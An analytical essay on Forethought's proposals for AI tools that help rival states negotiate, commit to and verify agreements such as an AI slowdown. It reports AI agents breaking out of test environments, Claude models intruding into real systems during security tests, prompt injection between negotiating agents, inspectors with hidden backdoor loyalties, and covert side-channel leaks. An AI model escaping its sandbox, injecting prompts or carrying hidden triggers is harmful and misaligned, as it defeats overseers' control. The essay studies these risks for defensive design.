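# Forethought's proposal for AI tools that help rivals negotiate, commit and verify agreements

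## What Forethought proposes and which obstacles to agreement it targets

Forethought is a nonprofit that researches how the world should handle the arrival of AI systems far more capable than people. Its researchers argue that AI could help rival states and companies strike deals that now fail, including deals not to race each other towards more powerful AI. They also argue that people should start building the tools for this well before anyone needs them. Forethought calls such tools "coordination technology", meaning anything that helps groups find, make and keep agreements.

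The proposal is based on an expectation that AI will greatly speed up technological progress, while treaties can still take years to negotiate. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to stand in for human researchers would set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI automates AI research and so speeds up its own progress, and then technology in general. Research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year. They estimate that AI's research effort grows at least 25-fold a year, because the hardware available for running models grows about 2.5-fold while the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold. Once AI's share of the effort rivals the human share, the total starts to grow at something like AI's rate, and they expect a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. To illustrate the effect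 on decision-making, they imagine the twentieth century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would then last 31 hours, and Kennedy would settle his response to Khrushchev's ultimatum in 20 minutes.

In a period like that, a country that takes shortcuts on safety may get ahead, and more careful countries lower their own standards to keep up. Suppose two rival powers, A and B, would both rather slow AI development together than race, but each fears being the only one to slow down. If neither can be sure the other will slow down, both race, even though both would have preferred to slow down together.

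MacAskill and Moorhouse address this problem in two short passages, on "cooperative AI" and "enabling trades". Three days after their paper appeared, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, turned the idea into a programme with three coordination tools: automated negotiation, automated verification or enforcement of treaties, and structured transparency, which means monitoring that answers a specific question, such as whether anyone is building a particular weapon, without the loss of privacy that ordinary surveillance involves. In April 2026 Cotton-Barratt, Oly Sourbut, Vaintrob and Rose Hadshar added designs in Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*. Their six technologies are fast facilitation of group decisions, automated negotiation, cheap AI arbitration of disputes, "background networking" that introduces people who could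 usefully cooperate, structured transparency for democratic oversight, and confidential monitoring and verification of deals. Companies could use the same tools to collude against the public, and a small group could use them to plan a coup, so the authors want to speed up only carefully chosen "defense-favoured" versions.

### Why good deals fail

Many trades that would benefit both sides never happen, and MacAskill and Moorhouse give four reasons. The simplest is that nobody discovers the trade. A and B could slow down in many ways. For example, they could cap the computing power that laboratories use for research, pause whenever a model passes some threshold, or let the leader keep its lead in return for a share of the benefits. Officials only have time to consider a handful of these options, and may miss the one that both governments would sign. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that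 AI systems could explore a large range of possible agreements and assess how different coalitions would view each one.

Bargaining also takes a lot of time and effort. Human negotiators can absorb and exchange only so much information, and the technology under discussion would keep changing while they talked. Automated negotiation is meant to reduce this burden. Each power would have its own AI delegate, and a neutral mediating system that both sides trust would search for terms acceptable to both.

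The need for secrecy blocks other deals. To settle on a fair limit, A might have to disclose how far its laboratories have got or the smallest lead it would accept, and B could use either fact against it. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that developers can make an AI system forget information, so two AI delegates could exchange secrets, output the agreed deal and retain nothing else.

The last obstacle is compliance. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that all major countries would probably prefer a world without biological weapons, but such an agreement is very hard to verify and enforce. If two rivals each want to slow down as long as the other does, they only need reliable information about each other. An AI inspector could supply it by examining one side's confidential data and reporting only the answers to agreed questions. If each would cheat given the chance, they also need a way to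 make their promises binding, such as a treaty bot, a third-party AI system that enforces the terms.

For an agreement on AI, compliance looks like the obstacle that matters most. The rivals already know that slowing down is an option, but they can't see into each other's data centres. Confidential monitoring would address this, but it is hard to achieve. Forethought orders its six technologies roughly by how achievable they are with present methods, and confidential monitoring comes last.

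These tools only remove obstacles to a deal that both sides already want. If one side expects to win the race and prefers winning to a joint slowdown, a mediator will find no deal that both would accept.

### The case for building the tools early

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt see reason to work on these tools now, even though better AI will make all of them easier to build. They accept that market forces will usually produce a valuable application soon after it becomes feasible, and that nobody is likely to bring one forward by decades. But markets need time and leave gaps. The possible speed-up may be only weeks or months for the most obviously profitable applications, but it could be many months or even years for those that are harder to imagine or less profitable.

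Businesses have plain reasons to buy tools for faster negotiation and arbitration, but Forethought expects governments to adopt them more slowly, which leaves a gap in diplomacy. It is more doubtful still about confidential monitoring, which may need large upfront investments while its benefits spread across everyone. Forethought looks to philanthropic and government money to fund that work.

A few months can decide whether a protective capability arrives before the danger it is meant to address. At the growth rate above, AI research effort multiplies 25-fold in a year and fivefold in six months. If a verification tool came half a year late, AI systems would be doing five times as much research as when it was due. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt add that arriving before the danger is not enough, since people also need time to build other systems on top of the tool.

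Forethought's remaining argument is that speeding up a technology takes less cooperation than slowing one down. Slowing one down requires nearly everyone to cooperate, because if some developers or investors hold back, others step in. Forethought notes in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) that a group that wants a beneficial application can build it themselves, and will meet less resistance than a group trying to stop something. This is true of building a tool but only partly true of using it. One rival can develop a neutral mediator alone, but the other still has to believe that it is neutral. Much of the value of starting early may come from years of low-stakes use, which could build that trust.

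Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt name four levers for bringing an application forward:

- Data and evaluation. A benchmark that grades negotiation tools gives developers a target, and can allow automated training of the kind that AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, got by playing against itself.
- Scaffolding, the software around a model that helps it carry out a particular task. The next generation of models may make a given scaffold obsolete, but it can still pay off if the gain falls in a critical period.
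- Compute allocation. As AI does more of the research, whoever decides where the chips go also decides which applications advance, so support from company leaders and governments becomes valuable.
- Barriers to adoption, such as poor interfaces, missing privacy technology or the lack of a trusted brand. MacAskill and Moorhouse gave an example in March 2025: American and British civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the most powerful models open to the general public.

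Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt conclude that perhaps around 30% of the people who work on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe) should focus on such applications now, and that more than half might do so later. They argue that the area is neglected, that entering early has benefits and that many people can easily work on it in parallel, but they do not calculate the figure. The recommendation covers much more than treaties, including forecasting tools, pandemic monitoring and the automation of AI safety research, and Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt do not say what share should go to coordination.

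Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue in Forethought's appendices that negotiation tools are peripheral to core AI progress, so work on them would probably have very little net effect on how soon the danger from AI arrives. The tools could shorten the time available by adding to the general excitement and attracting investment, or lengthen it by drawing talented people away from other AI work. For applications closer to the core, such as automated research, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that speeding up AI is a real drawback, which must be weighed against the benefit of having the application sooner.

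The reply is persuasive for a negotiation app built on an existing model, but weaker for the more ambitious versions. An AI delegate able to negotiate a treaty would have to plan, model an opponent and handle long technical documents, and a benchmark that rewards those abilities could make models better at many other tasks. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge the general problem in a footnote and say they prefer metrics with less spillover into other abilities.

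One objection is that early work on these tools is futile because they will arrive anyway. Forethought calls their eventual development "close to inevitable", but argues that early work can still influence which versions people build, how seriously builders take the harms, and how soon and how widely the tools spread. Its appendices acknowledge more directly that early work could be wasted. Private investment might have filled the same gap, cheap automated labour might later reproduce years of work in a moment, and a change of method might make the work irrelevant, as deep learning did to earlier translation software. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt reply that markets may take a year or two to adjust, and that funders can choose areas where commercial incentives are poor. They also favour good datasets over scaffolding tied to particular models, although scaffolding is one of their own four levers.

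Together, these replies support a narrower programme than one would expect from the 30% figure. There is a good case for investing early and deliberately in confidential verification, where incentives are weak and lead times are long. The case for everyday negotiation software is much weaker, except as practice for more serious uses.

### Uptake, and the demand for agreements in 2026

Evidence that others have taken up the idea comes mostly from Forethought itself. Its *Donate* page says that its research on AI tools "informed" a call for fellows by the Future of Life Foundation, and that Forethought's research led to the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund, a venture capital firm founded by Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator. Neither result proves much. The foundation had supported Cotton-Barratt's work on the original paper, as Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt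 acknowledge, so its interest was not independent. Elsewhere, the same page says only that Forethought "helped to catalyze" the fund, and it does not connect the fund with coordination tools in particular.

Political interest grew faster, and for other reasons. In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter that comes close to Forethought's programme. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). In September, after AI agents had broken out of test environments and into outside systems, the heads of the largest companies joined in. By mid-September, analysts were assessing their commitments in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means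 for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). Shortly before a White House meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi later that month, Hyams (2026) noted in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism* that AI was on the agenda.

Governments were meanwhile taking separate approaches to AI governance. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that 29 countries signed the agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization, while the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI. The United States sent only working-level representation to the United Nations' first global dialogue on AI governance. Its June executive order on frontier models set up a voluntary scheme and expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing. A deal is still possible, but this behaviour suggests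 that bargaining costs are not the only obstacle to the two powers agreeing on a slowdown.

Part of the reluctance comes from the fear of losing a race, and Forethought has since examined whether that fear is justified. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) defines pacing as running frontier research below its maximum speed, for instance by capping the compute laboratories use for it, while continuing to deploy AI. He takes the safety case as given, considers only national security, and answers the title's question with "Probably" in the abstract on Forethought's *Our research* page.

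Parrack argues that the American lead in compute is more secure than its lead of a few months in research, which a rival could erode by stealing model weights or training its own systems on the outputs of American ones. He puts the US compute advantage over China at about nine to one. A leading American laboratory has roughly 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. He estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast, close to the square root of the ratio, because research does not divide neatly among more workers. The United States could use some of that margin for safety and still keep up. It could also deploy far more AI. If China's total compute is one unit and China put half of it into research, the United States could match that amount and have 8.5 units left for deployment to China's 0.5, a ratio of 17 to one. Parrack adds that pacing might slow research only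 a little, given that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

The size of the advantage depends on what one counts. The UN's scientific panel, as Tanner and colleagues summarise it, gives the United States about 75% and China about 15% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, a ratio of five to one. With that ratio, the 17 in Parrack's example falls to nine. His conclusion still holds, but with less room for error. He worries most about combinations of failures, such as slowing down while export controls on chips also fail.

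If Parrack is right, a moderate slowdown may need no treaty, and power A in the example can slow down on its own. Whether that is enough depends on how long the slowdown has to last. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on 30 November 2026 that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replied that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Because that is far longer than the American lead over China, he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate.

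## How AI delegates and mediators would negotiate

In Forethought's design for automated negotiation, the delegates have to learn what their principals want before bargaining. If rivals A and B were discussing a joint slowdown, A's delegate would first read A's policy documents and ask officials about anything the documents leave unclear, such as whether A cares more about keeping its lead or about the length of the slowdown. It would use the answers to build a model of what A wants, then work out how B is likely to bargain and choose a strategy.

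During the talks, the delegate consults the officials only when a question is important and it cannot confidently predict their answer. This saves a lot of time, but it depends on the delegate recognizing when it is unsure. At the end, the officials receive a proposal with an analysis of the trade-offs and an explanation of why better terms would be hard to get.

The neutral mediator talks to the delegates or directly to the people they represent, and hears things that the parties would not tell each other. It looks for deals that everyone would approve of and proposes them to the delegates. A trusted third party could run the mediator for everyday purposes. For higher stakes, Forethought suggests a cryptographically secure system whose code everyone can read, but concedes that the necessary security does not exist yet. No one knows how to make a delegate serve the real interests of the person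 it represents instead of just pleasing them, either. Forethought therefore recommends practising on small matters first, such as setting an office thermostat.

### Forgetting as a bargaining tool

Suppose A demands a nine-month lead over B but would settle for three months, while B would tolerate six. Any lead between three and six months would suit both. If A admits its minimum, B will offer only three months, but if A keeps quiet, the talks may collapse even though a deal was available. A human diplomat who learns A's minimum cannot unlearn it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that AI delegates could forget everything except the agreed deal. A could then reveal its minimum and lose little if the talks failed.

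Even if the delegates forgot everything, the outcome would reveal some information. If they settle on four months, B learns that A's minimum was no higher than four. If they find no deal, each side learns something about the other's limits.

*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) formalises the idea for an inventor selling an invention. The buyer won't pay without seeing it, but once she has seen it, she doesn't need to pay. In the model, the invention has a value ω between 0 and 1, which only the seller knows. He can show the buyer all or part of it, and the part he shows is ω̂. Without her investment, he can realise only a fraction α₀ of the value. If she takes what she has seen and pays nothing, she gains ω̂ and he keeps only α₀(ω − ω̂). He foresees this and shows her nothing, so he gets α₀ω and she gets nothing. For example, if an invention is worth $100 million with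 the buyer's backing and $40 million without it, the seller doesn't disclose it and $60 million of value is lost.

The proposed solution is to let AI agents bargain inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer chip. The chip keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only for computation. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, this protects the data even if an attacker has compromised the operating system. The hardware can also produce an attestation, a cryptographic statement identifying the program it is running, so both sides can check the program before giving it secrets.

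The buyer gives her agent a budget, and the seller gives his agent the invention. Inside the sealed environment, the seller's agent shows the invention to the buyer's agent and they bargain over the price. If both accept, the program releases the invention and the payment together. If either declines, the program deletes the session. The buyer can no longer take the invention without paying, so the seller has no reason to hide any of it.

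Stephenson and colleagues assume that the agents split the gains from trade equally, which gives the seller a share θ = (1 + α₀)/2 of the value. In the example, the seller receives $70 million, up from $40 million, and the buyer keeps $30 million, up from nothing. They prove that full disclosure at this price is the only equilibrium if the hardware is secure enough and the agents serve their principals faithfully.

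Other cryptographic methods can prove a single fact about an invention without revealing the rest, but the buyer has to know which facts to ask about. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who gets proof that something can lift 10,000 pounds, thinks she is buying a forklift, and receives an elephant.

The agents may also make mistakes. In the model, the seller's agent rejects any offer that is too low. If the seller's share is 60%, random payment errors wipe out the buyer's expected profit once they can be as large as 0.4, on a scale where the best invention is worth 1. Capping the budget of the buyer's agent raises that threshold to 0.6, but half the deals still fail because every underpayment leads to a rejection.

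### How large a secret the hardware can protect

Attackers can break sealed hardware, so Stephenson and colleagues also estimate how valuable a secret it can hold. They divide the secret among several hardware providers so that at least k of them must collude to read it. The secret is safe if collusion does not pay:

(1 − p) × ω/k ≤ p × C

Here p is the probability that someone detects the conspiracy, and C is what detection would cost each provider. The authors assume five providers, any three of which could rebuild the secret, and a 4.4% chance of detection. They put C at $7.5 billion, roughly what a provider would lose if its confidential computing business collapsed. The limit is then about $1 billion. A seller with a more valuable secret would disclose only part of it.

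This is a serious weakness for rival governments. The secrets of a leading AI laboratory are probably worth far more than $1 billion, and an intelligence agency, unlike a cloud provider, wouldn't lose customers by breaking into a chip. Ethereum, the blockchain project, advises against using such hardware where a state might gain physical access to it or compromise its supply chain. A and B would have to worry about both. They could start by trusting the hardware with only their bargaining positions, since A's minimum acceptable lead is a less valuable secret than the design of its models.

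### Whether agents recognise a secure environment

A delegate should disclose everything only if it is in a sealed environment, but a language model can judge what machine it is running on only from the text in its prompt and the results of any tools it calls. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) tested how ten models respond to such evidence. Each model played an inventor's agent and answered a message in which a buyer's agent asked for full technical details. They ran each model five times on each of ten inventions under each of four conditions, for 2,000 runs in total.

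In three of the four conditions, the prompt told the agent that it was in a trusted execution environment, and in the fourth that it was not. In two of those three, the agent also had to call a tool, which returned either a passed or a failed attestation. A separate model then scored each reply from 0 for no disclosure to 1 for full disclosure.

| What the agent was told | All ten models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o |
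|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sealed environment | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Sealed environment, no proof | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Sealed environment, attestation passed | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.22 |
| Sealed environment, attestation failed | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.01 |

A failed attestation made all ten models disclose less than they did when security was claimed without proof. Average disclosure fell below the level for agents told they had no protection. A passed attestation hardly changed the average, because increases in seven models were offset by decreases in the other three. Claude Sonnet 4.6 more than doubled its disclosure, while GPT-4o cut its by about 71%. GPT-5.2 disclosed nearly everything without any proof of security, which creates a different risk because anyone can write a false claim into a prompt.

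None of the agents ran in sealed hardware, which would have hidden their replies from the researchers too. A bigger problem is that Bottazzi and Park treat how much an agent discloses as a measure of how safe the agent thinks disclosure is. The buyer's agent asked for everything before naming a price, so some agents may have held back for ordinary bargaining reasons. The prompt also let the agent decide how much to disclose, whereas in the theory, an inventor who trusts the hardware would order the agent to reveal everything. Ordinary software could check the attestation before the agent receives the secret, so the language model would not have to judge it.

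In an earlier experiment, Bottazzi and Park had language models play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and alliances, and gave some of them confidential talks of the same kind. They expected stronger alliances, but these models exchanged fewer messages and formed fewer and weaker alliances. Bottazzi and Park suspect that the models did not understand the protection they had.

### Why a mediator cannot remove every reason to lie

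Sealed hardware can protect the information parties disclose, but it cannot make them disclose it truthfully. An inventor cannot easily exaggerate an invention that the buyer's agent can inspect, but nobody can inspect A's minimum acceptable lead in the same way, because it is a preference. A could tell the mediator that it needs a five-month lead when three months would do, hoping for a better settlement.

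Forethought accepts that, because of "impossibility theorems", misleading the mediator will sometimes be worthwhile, but it does not name the theorems. In the comments on the LessWrong version, *defense favoured coordination design sketches*, a co-author gives the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem as a central example. The theorem, published in 1983, concerns a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation, when a worthwhile trade may or may not exist. If both pursue their own interests, can walk away, and receive no outside subsidy, no procedure can guarantee that every worthwhile trade goes ahead.

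Suppose the seller's cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The mediator asks both for their figures and, if the buyer's is higher, sets the price halfway between them. If both report honestly, a seller with a cost of 0.4 and a buyer with a value of 0.6 trade at 0.5. But the seller can push the price up by overstating his cost, and the buyer can push it down by understating her value. In the standard equilibrium of this game, the seller reports two-thirds of his cost plus 1/4, or about 0.52, and the buyer reports two-thirds of her value plus 1/12, or about 0.48. Because the buyer's figure is now lower than the seller's, there is no deal, and the parties lose a trade worth 0.2.

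With these strategies, trade happens only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/4. The average gain is 9/64, about 84% of the 1/6 that would be gained if every worthwhile trade went ahead. No mediator can do better in this example. Seven in sixteen of the worthwhile trades fail, but they are the ones with the least to gain.

A mediator can make honesty the best strategy here, but only by committing in advance to refuse any deal worth less than 1/4. Diplomats might find this hard to accept. If the mediator announces that there is no deal, A and B may suspect that it has rejected a small one and ask for another round. If they expect another round, they have a reason to exaggerate in the first.

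One commenter on *defense favoured coordination design sketches* suggested that designers might as well accept the loss and reward honesty. Others hoped that reputation, repeated dealings, or adding more parties and issues to the talks would reduce it, though they had no theorem to support this. Another suggestion was that real parties are not rational enough to work out the best lie. That may be true of human negotiators, but it becomes less reassuring as AI delegates improve.

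The theorem is less of a problem for the most valuable treaties, because it applies only when the parties are unsure whether a worthwhile deal exists. If everyone knows that A and B both strongly prefer a joint slowdown to a race, some fixed terms may suit both, whatever their exact preferences. A mediator could propose those terms without asking either side for the worst terms it would accept.

### What AI negotiators have done in tests

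The Habermas Machine, a 2024 Google DeepMind system, was an early example of AI mediation. It drafted statements that members of a discussion group could agree on. Forethought cites it as evidence that AI can help groups reach decisions, but the participants were looking for common ground rather than trying to win concessions from each other.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of agents that bargain against each other, a tournament with 253 participants from more than 50 countries. Each participant wrote instructions for an agent, and every agent negotiated with every other over a lease, a job offer or the sale of a chair, in about 120,000 negotiations in total. The lease and job negotiations covered several issues, so both sides could gain by trading concessions. All the agents ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so the tournament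 compared different instructions but not stronger and weaker models.

Agents with instructions that emphasised warmth, meaning being friendly and understanding the other side's needs, reached deals more often. In the negotiations over several issues, they also earned more overall. But when they reached a deal, they got less out of it than colder agents, while dominant agents got more. A government might still prefer a warm delegate if failing to agree would be worse than accepting mediocre terms. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that prompt injection, in which one agent uses text designed to override the other's instructions, could be an effective tactic, so treaty delegates would need strong protection against it.

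In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared nine models. A buyer's agent with a budget haggled for up to 30 rounds with a seller's agent that knew the wholesale cost. They used 50 products from a collection of cars, electronics and property, and each model played both roles against every model.

Stronger models generally won better terms. OpenAI's o3 did best at getting discounts as a buyer and resisting them as a seller, while the much older GPT-3.5 was the weakest overall. Most models made about 9.6 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5 when selling, and GPT-4.1 made 13.3 times as much. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models got better terms than smaller ones. The seller's model made more difference than the buyer's. With GPT-3.5 as the seller, the choice of buyer changed the average discount by only 2.6 percentage points, but with GPT-3.5 as the buyer,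 the choice of seller changed the discount by up to 14.9 points. But o3 closed fewer deals than average at every budget level, which would be a serious fault in a treaty negotiator.

Some agents exceeded their budgets, sold below cost or paid more than the retail price, and others haggled without reaching a deal. Buyers with large budgets settled for smaller discounts, despite instructions to get the lowest possible price. A delegate that knows the least its government will accept might likewise give in too soon. In this experiment the budget was only an instruction in the prompt, whereas the agent in Stephenson and colleagues' model cannot spend more than its principal has given it. A delegate's most important limits should therefore be built into the surrounding software, where it cannot ignore them.

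All nine models are now well behind the frontier, and newer ones probably make fewer such mistakes. But a stronger agent's advantage comes from the gap between the two sides, which may remain even as models improve. If A has better models than B, B can expect poor terms and may refuse to let AI systems negotiate. Forethought recognises that earlier or better access to coordination tools could shift the balance of power.

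Both sides could use the same model, but B might not trust one that A's companies had built. A commenter on *defense favoured coordination design sketches* also warned that negotiation systems built on one model would share its weaknesses and any bias towards particular positions. A mediator that divides the gains by a rule fixed in advance may be a better option, because the result would depend less on bargaining skill. The stronger delegate could still have an advantage in deciding what to tell the mediator.

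### Cartels, criminals and coup plotters

Tools that let rivals bargain in secret could also help companies fix prices or officers plan a coup. Plotters now risk being reported whenever they approach a possible ally. A confidential mediator could compare people's intentions, reveal them only if everyone agreed, and otherwise delete the record, which would leave investigators much less evidence to find.

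Forethought also fears that automated systems may gradually reward good behaviour less. People have reason to behave well partly because others will then cooperate with them.

Forethought replies that the benefits are very large, and that the rest of society could use the same tools to organise against plotters. Small groups with clear common interests can already coordinate fairly easily, so making coordination easier might help large, scattered groups more. Forethought also wants developers to choose designs that favour defence. Its examples of designs with little potential for misuse are transparent facilitation of group decisions and "charter tech", tools that help people understand how an institution's rules will work in practice, provided access is widespread.

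Both examples depend on openness, but A and B need confidentiality, which Forethought singles out as especially prone to abuse. A public body could run a mediator that served only governments, but that would not stop conspirators from setting up their own. Forethought says it is not yet confident which designs are best, and considers it an open question whether the benefits outweigh the harms.

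## How AI inspectors would check compliance without exposing secrets

Suppose A and B have agreed to slow down, and B wants to check that A is complying. B could send inspectors to walk through A's data centres and read its research files, but they would learn how A trains its models and where its security is weak. If A shows them only a few buildings and a summary, they learn only what A wants them to know. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) points out that the political feasibility of AI agreements can depend on whether states can tell if the others are complying. A deal can therefore fail because A cannot accept any inspection thorough enough to reassure B.

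An AI inspector might get round this problem, because its operators can restrict what it reports and erase what it has read.

### Forethought's design

A and B first hire an AI inspector together and agree on the questions it has to answer, such as whether A has trained a model above a certain size since the deal began. A has to vet these questions, because B could use a harmless-looking one to gather intelligence.

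The inspector then reads all of A's data. In Forethought's sketch, it keeps a map of hypotheses, records how strongly each piece of evidence supports them, and searches the files for anything that would settle the open ones. It also asks for missing material that seems important. For example, if A's training logs accounted for only 60% of the electricity its data centres had used, the inspector would ask what the rest was for.

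At the end of the inspection, A and B receive the same report. One part answers the agreed questions, and the other describes how good the inspector's access was and whether it found attempts to distort its conclusions. B needs both parts, since "no sign of cheating" means little if A withheld half the files. The operator then deletes A's data.

This version depends on an operator that both sides trust to run the inspector honestly and delete the data. Two companies could use an auditing firm, but the United States and China would struggle to agree on an operator. In Forethought's more ambitious version, both sides would trust verified hardware and code instead. They would need proof that the machine runs the agreed program, keeps no data and sends out only the report. Sealed chips with attestation are one possible way to prove this. Forethought also imagines robot inspectors that visit A's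 offices and interview its employees.

The format of the inspector's report limits how much it can leak. Twenty yes-or-no answers convey at most 20 bits of information, however much the inspector has read. A written explanation can convey far more, but B will want one before accusing A of anything.

Forethought distinguishes this tool from "structured transparency for democratic oversight", in which citizens hold their own institutions to account. AI systems would compare a public body's internal records with its public claims and flag any serious mismatch for people to review. A more ambitious version would do this continuously, inside a secure environment where no human can see the full dataset. Forethought suggests such oversight might have prevented the British Post Office scandal, in which hundreds of people were wrongly prosecuted over its Horizon IT system. A rival state agrees to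 an inspection as part of a bargain, but a public body may resist, and new laws may be needed to make it hand over its data. Forethought thinks current AI systems can already do the basic comparison with decent reliability. Checking an institution that is actively falsifying its records is much harder, and an inspector working between rivals has to be able to do it.

### Models as trusted intermediaries

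Cryptographers can already prove a single fact about secret data, and multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their inputs. But these methods work best when someone can write the question as an exact calculation. That might be possible for checking whether a training run exceeded the limit, but not for judging whether research was meant to get round the treaty.

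Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* that a capable model could take on such questions by acting as the trusted third party. They would restrict the model's inputs and outputs, explicitly control where information can flow, and make the system stateless, so that it carries nothing over from one job to the next. This approach would give up some of the certainty of a mathematical proof to handle tasks that cryptography cannot yet manage.

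*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) proposes running generative models inside trusted execution environments. The system should do its task correctly, protect the inputs and the computation, and leave the model as useful as before for other work. It should also produce tamper-resistant evidence of what it computed, add little overhead and serve several parties at once. In the paper's comparison, only its own design meets all six requirements. None of them covers whether the input data are genuine, which would be B's main worry.

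### What a clean report is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that B thinks there is a 10% chance that A is cheating, and that the inspector catches 90% of cheats and wrongly flags 5% of parties that comply. In 1,000 such inspections, 100 parties would be cheating, and the inspector would flag 90 of them and miss 10. It would also flag 45 of the 900 that comply.

A clean report would then lower the chance that A is cheating from 10% to about 1.2%, because only 10 of the 865 parties cleared by the inspector would be cheats. A flag would be less conclusive, because only 90 of the 135 parties flagged would be cheating, or two in three.

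These figures hold only if the data contains evidence of the cheating. If A runs the forbidden project on separate computers and keeps every trace of it out of the files, the inspector receives the same data it would if A were complying, so it flags A only 5% of the time.

| Where the evidence is | Chance of cheating after a clean report | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|
| Always in the data | 1.2% | 67% |
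| Kept out by half the cheats | 5.8% | 51% |
| Kept out by all the cheats | 10% | 10% |

In the last row, B has learned nothing, since its suspicion began at 10% and is still 10%. A better model would not help, because the inspector would be reading the wrong files.

False accusations would add up too. If the inspector's errors were independent, monthly inspections of a compliant country would have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm in a year. B might respond by leaving the treaty, or both sides might learn to ignore alarms.

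A second inspection after each flag would help a great deal. If a second inspector was equally accurate, made errors independently of the first, and also flagged A, the chance that A was cheating would rise from 67% to about 97%. Two copies of one model would probably make the same mistakes, so the second inspector would have to be quite different from the first. Forethought suggests a right of rebuttal that would let institutions under democratic oversight supply more data when they think a flag is wrong. A could use the same right, as long as the extra data went to the inspector and not to B.

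### How A could fool the inspector

A could also forge the records. Powerful AI would make this easier by generating years of consistent emails, logs and budgets that made a laboratory appear to follow the rules.

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes a way to stop A from rewriting records later. Devices on the network cables record the data centre's traffic. A keeps the records, and B receives only a hash of each one, a short fingerprint computed from its contents. Later, B picks some records at random, and A must put them into a secure environment that sends B an answer in an agreed format. An altered record would no longer match its hash. If A had falsified 1% of the records and B checked 300, B would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one falsified record. The method works only on cables that have a recording device, so it cannot reveal a data centre that B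 does not know about.

A could counterfeit the inspector's whole environment instead of individual files, for example by showing it a copy of A's computer network with the forbidden project removed. Forethought proposes that developers start by building a system that tries to tell real environments from counterfeit ones and measuring how often it succeeds.

Recent incidents show that models can get this wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during security tests. By September, Anthropic had found a fourth incident and published an assessment of all four. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted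 evidence that their surroundings were real.

The models gave too much weight to what they had been told about their situation, and A would control much of what a treaty inspector was told. The testers misled Claude by accident, but a cheating government would try hard to deceive the inspector. The incidents are limited as evidence, because Claude mistook a real environment for a fake one, while an inspector would more often be at risk of mistaking a fake environment for a real one. Four incidents are also too few to establish an error rate.

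The same assessment also offers encouraging evidence that an AI inspector could read large amounts of material. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that a simpler scan had picked out, more than any human team could read. Claude found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. However, Anthropic owned the transcripts and had no reason to hide anything from its own search.

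The inspector might have a hidden loyalty. Whoever trained it could have taught it to overlook violations whenever a certain phrase appeared in a file. Attestation can prove that the agreed model is running, but not that it has no hidden loyalty. B could bring its own inspector, but A would then fear that the inspector was a spy. The two sides could each supply a model, run both on the same data and release only short answers in a fixed format. Disagreements would lead to a further inspection.

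Secrets can also leak through side channels, unintended signals such as changes in a machine's timing or power use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) specifies a gateway that would remove timing signals, analogue signals and messages hidden in network traffic headers. It uses passive optical splitters, and random numbers from a coin-flip procedure, so that A and B don't have to trust the same processor. The gateway is meant to stop A from smuggling out the results of undeclared work, but A's secrets could leak to B by similar routes.

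The harm from a small leak would depend on the secret. At 1,000 bits per second, leaking a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter would take about 250 years, while leaking a page of notes on a new training method would take less than a minute. Limits on the leak rate can therefore protect A's models much better than its ideas.

### Counting chips instead

The main alternative relies on physical evidence. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising things to verify, partly because advanced AI requires it. A large data centre is much harder to hide than a file, and inspectors can count the chips and measure the electricity they use.

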